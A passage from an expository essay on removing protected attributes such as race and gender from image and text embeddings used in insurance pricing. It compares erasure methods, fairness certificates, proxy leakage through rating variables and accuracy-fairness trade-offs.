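Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, gave insurance rates as one example of a decision that should ignore race and gender. They had no insurance data, so they used Twitter messages. They trained an encoder to predict a message's sentiment while hiding the author's race, which an earlier study had estimated from location and wording. By the end of training, the adversary, a classifier trained to predict race from the encoder's output, was right 49.0% of the time, about the same as guessing.

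The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary. It predicted race with 56.0% accuracy on the same test messages and 59.7% on messages not used in the adversarial training. Without any removal, accuracy had been 64.5%. In a second task, new classifiers recovered race with 63.1% accuracy, gender with 58.5% and age with 57.3%. Larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once helped somewhat, but none removed the information completely.

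The adversary's failure meant only that the encoder had learned to evade that adversary. An insurer therefore cannot rely on the adversary's final score as evidence of removal and has to train new probes on the finished embedding. The experiment is old and used a small text model, but *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) found that protected attributes were still partly recoverable after more recent adversarial methods.

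### Stronger erasure and certificates

Akbari and colleagues try to stop nonlinear probes from recovering D by using a measure of dependence that, in theory, is zero only when the embedding and D are independent. Their method retrains a small encoder many times, reducing this measure a little each time while preserving information for the main task. On embeddings of biographies, it made men and women within each profession hard to tell apart while keeping the professions distinct. With a finite sample, the measure can reliably detect only fairly smooth relationships. They also tested the method on language models, not images.

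There may be no general way to remove a characteristic completely from an embedding. *LEACE* includes a conjecture that nobody can feasibly protect an embedding against every nonlinear probe without damaging it unless they know in detail how the data arose. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a function that guarantees perfect erasure, but the function requires the probabilities of a finite set of possible embeddings, which are hard to estimate from a small sample. Almost every house has a different image embedding, so an insurer would first have to group the embeddings into a limited number of types.

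Recent results on images are mixed. *FairSplit* (2026) tested a method on face photographs with five encoders. The method reduced the difference between groups in a classifier's predictions by 45% to 56% in one collection and by 38% to 65% in another, but it also lowered performance by an amount that varied by encoder. He et al. tested LEACE on 85 pairs of facial attributes with four encoders. After LEACE, probes detecting one attribute among people who shared the other kept 91.5% to 97.3% of their advantage over guessing.

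Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, offer a certificate. The user chooses a limit, ε, and an acceptable risk of failure, δ. Any yes-or-no decision based on the embedding should then satisfy

|P(yes | group A) − P(yes | group B)| ≤ ε

whatever model makes the decision. If ε is 0.08 and the groups are the same size, no probe can identify the group correctly more than 54% of the time.

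To issue the certificate, the method trains an encoder on one part of the labelled data, then trains an adversary to produce the largest gap it can. It measures that gap on held-out data and calculates an upper confidence limit. If the limit is above ε, the method returns "No Solution Found". It does not try another encoder, because with enough attempts one would pass by luck.

With δ set at 10%, the encoders stayed within the chosen limit in at least 90% of runs on three data sets, and the method found a solution at least 90% of the time. The data sets were tables of information about people's income and health, so the results may not carry over to photographs. The guarantee assumes that the adversary is close to the best possible one and that future customers resemble those in the data. It covers decisions based only on the embedding, whereas an insurer would combine the embedding with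 its rating variables, X.

### How rating variables can bring the characteristic back

In the earlier exclusive-or example, a probe could predict D from Z only by combining Z with X. That probe had to be nonlinear, but after linear erasure a simple GLM can sometimes predict D by combining the two.

Suppose half the houses are old and the two groups are the same size, but group A owns 80% of the old houses and 20% of the new ones. An embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 for an old house and 0 for a new one, and the second is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. LEACE turns the second number into a constant. It also lowers the first number by 0.3 for group A and raises it by 0.3 for group B, so that the averages match:

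| First number after LEACE | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Old house | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| New house | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Group average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A linear probe given only the embedding does no better than guessing. But the insurer also has the building's age in X. If the GLM subtracts 1 from the number for each old house, the result is −0.3 for all of group A's houses and 0.3 for all of group B's. If group A's houses cost $200 to insure and group B's cost $100, the GLM's prices can match those amounts exactly, as if it had a column for D.

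He and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If a rating variable is associated with D and the cleaned embedding still helps a linear model predict that variable, the embedding must remain linearly related to D among houses with the same value of the variable. Even a perfect eraser would not solve the problem. If building age is associated with D, an embedding that is independent of D but contains information about age must reveal something about D to anyone who knows the age.

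An insurer should therefore test the cleaned embedding together with X. It should also refit the pricing model and check claim costs by group.

### Losing information about the house

Erasure can also remove information that the insurer has a good reason to use. In the earlier hail example, worn roofs were more common in group A but were not a proxy for it. If an embedding were a single number measuring roof wear, LEACE would turn it into a constant, and the insurer would have to charge every house the same price. A longer embedding loses only one direction when D has two groups, but roof wear may make up much of that direction. If the insurer also records the roof's age in X, the GLM can recover some of the lost accuracy.

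A certificate that limits the gap between groups has the same difficulty. If a surcharge for worn roofs applied to 40% of group A and 20% of group B, the gap would be 20 percentage points. An embedding that recorded roof wear accurately could not meet a limit of 8 points, even though the surcharge matched the cost of hail damage.

He and colleagues measured this kind of loss on the chest X-rays discussed earlier. After LEACE removed information about the chest tube, the AUC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Nearly three quarters of the loss came from comparisons between patients with a tube and patients without one. Collapsed lungs that doctors had treated with a tube became harder to recognise than untreated ones. By analogy, a worn roof in group A could become harder to distinguish from a sound roof in group B.

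A neural network lost much less accuracy, with its AUC falling from 0.918 to 0.897. Neural networks used as probes can also still find the removed attribute, so an insurer with a GLM could lose a lot of accuracy and gain little protection against a more flexible model.

The researchers' alternative, TC-LEACE, measures the embedding's covariance with the tube separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung, and removes only this within-group covariance. With TC-LEACE, the linear classifier's AUC was 0.865, and the tube was about as hard to detect among patients with the same diagnosis as after ordinary LEACE (0.767 against 0.771). In the house example, TC-LEACE would leave the building-age number unchanged and remove all information about the group that cannot be inferred from building age.

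This requires labels for both D and the permitted variable, with enough houses in every combination. Ten yes-or-no rating variables have 1,024 combinations, so an insurer would probably have to protect only a few important facts, such as roof condition. The benefit also depends on a strong association between D and the permitted variable. Across all 85 pairs of facial attributes, where the association was mostly weak, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

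### Pricing only on named features

An insurer can avoid the need for erasure by keeping the embedding out of the pricing model. Instead, it decides in advance which visible features could plausibly cause a loss, such as a worn roof or a tree close enough to fall on the house, and extracts only those from the photograph. Blier-Wong advises insurers to define each feature first, so that it means the same thing in every case. The insurer needs photographs with reliable labels for these features, but it needs D only to audit the result.

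An insurer that leaves out the embedding loses the accuracy it would have added. For sewer backup and water damage in Quebec City, the best embedding cut deviance by little more than 1%, and named features might recover part of that gain. The loss could be even smaller for an insurer that already has a detailed territory model.

The main objection is that a named feature can still be a proxy, as the window bars were for water damage. Requiring a physical justification would exclude the bars, since they do not cause leaks, but it would not guarantee the right weight for a worn roof, as with engine power in European car insurance. Still, an auditor with data on D can check the weight given to roof wear in a model of claim costs, and an owner can dispute whether the roof is worn. Neither is practical for an unnamed number in an embedding.

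### Correcting the price

*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* leaves the embedding unchanged. The insurer first models claim costs using both X and D. For each set of permitted inputs, it then looks for the probabilities closest to the original ones under which a small proportional change in D would not affect the price. These probabilities must also leave the expected claim cost for those inputs unchanged. Like the discrimination-free price, the method needs D in the claims data but not for a new customer.

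The second condition prevents some customers from subsidising others, and the estimate of expected cost loses no accuracy. But if the price is simply that expected cost, the method cannot change it, so it remains the unaware price, including any proxy effect. The method can change only prices that depend on more than the average, such as those that give extra weight to large losses. The researchers leave indirect discrimination for future work.

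They reply that an insurer can drop the second condition, which would let the expected cost change too. Premiums might then no longer cover claims, and the result could depend on how the insurer codes the groups. In the paper's simplest example, the expected cost is β₁x + β₂xD, and its sensitivity to D is β₂x times the average value of D among customers with inputs x. If the groups are coded −1 and 1, the sensitivity is zero when both are equally likely. If they are coded 0 and 1, it is zero only when nobody belongs to the group coded 1. This dependence on coding is a serious weakness for race, where any numbers are arbitrary.

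### Trading accuracy against fairness

In *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026) treat accuracy and fairness as goals that an insurer has to balance. They combine several pricing models and use a search algorithm to find the Pareto front, the set of combinations that cannot improve on one goal without doing worse on another. A second procedure then selects a compromise from this set.

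The goals are predictive accuracy, similar average premiums for men and women, similar prices for similar customers, and little estimated change in price if a customer's gender were different. The researchers tested the approach on two car insurance datasets, with 100,000 and 17,001 policies. Both recorded gender, which the method needs to fit and score the models.

One of the models, a close relative of concept erasure, predicts each rating variable from gender and keeps only the part that gender does not explain. It came closest to equal average premiums, especially with a GLM, but did poorly on the two goals that concern individual customers. Boonen and colleagues attribute the poor results to distortions that the adjustment causes in the customer data. A simpler explanation for part of the problem is that the adjustment uses each customer's own gender, so a man and a woman with identical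 records can receive different prices. LEACE avoids this because it applies the same formula to everyone.

The same kind of subtraction can make an attribute easier to detect. When He and colleagues applied it to the chest X-ray embeddings, a neural network's AUC for detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than with the unaltered embeddings.

The loss of accuracy depends on which compromise the insurer chooses. The most accurate model used gender directly. A flexible model built from decision trees generally predicted claims better than a GLM but produced larger disparities. In the larger data set, several models adjusted for fairness charged young women more than their expected claim cost and young men less.

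A critic could object that a ban on using race should not be balanced against accuracy, and that a good overall score could hide a proxy effect. Boonen and colleagues present the front as a decision aid, and their approach at least requires an insurer to state what it is giving up. A regulator could narrow the choice by setting a maximum proxy effect and letting the insurer pick the most accurate model below it.
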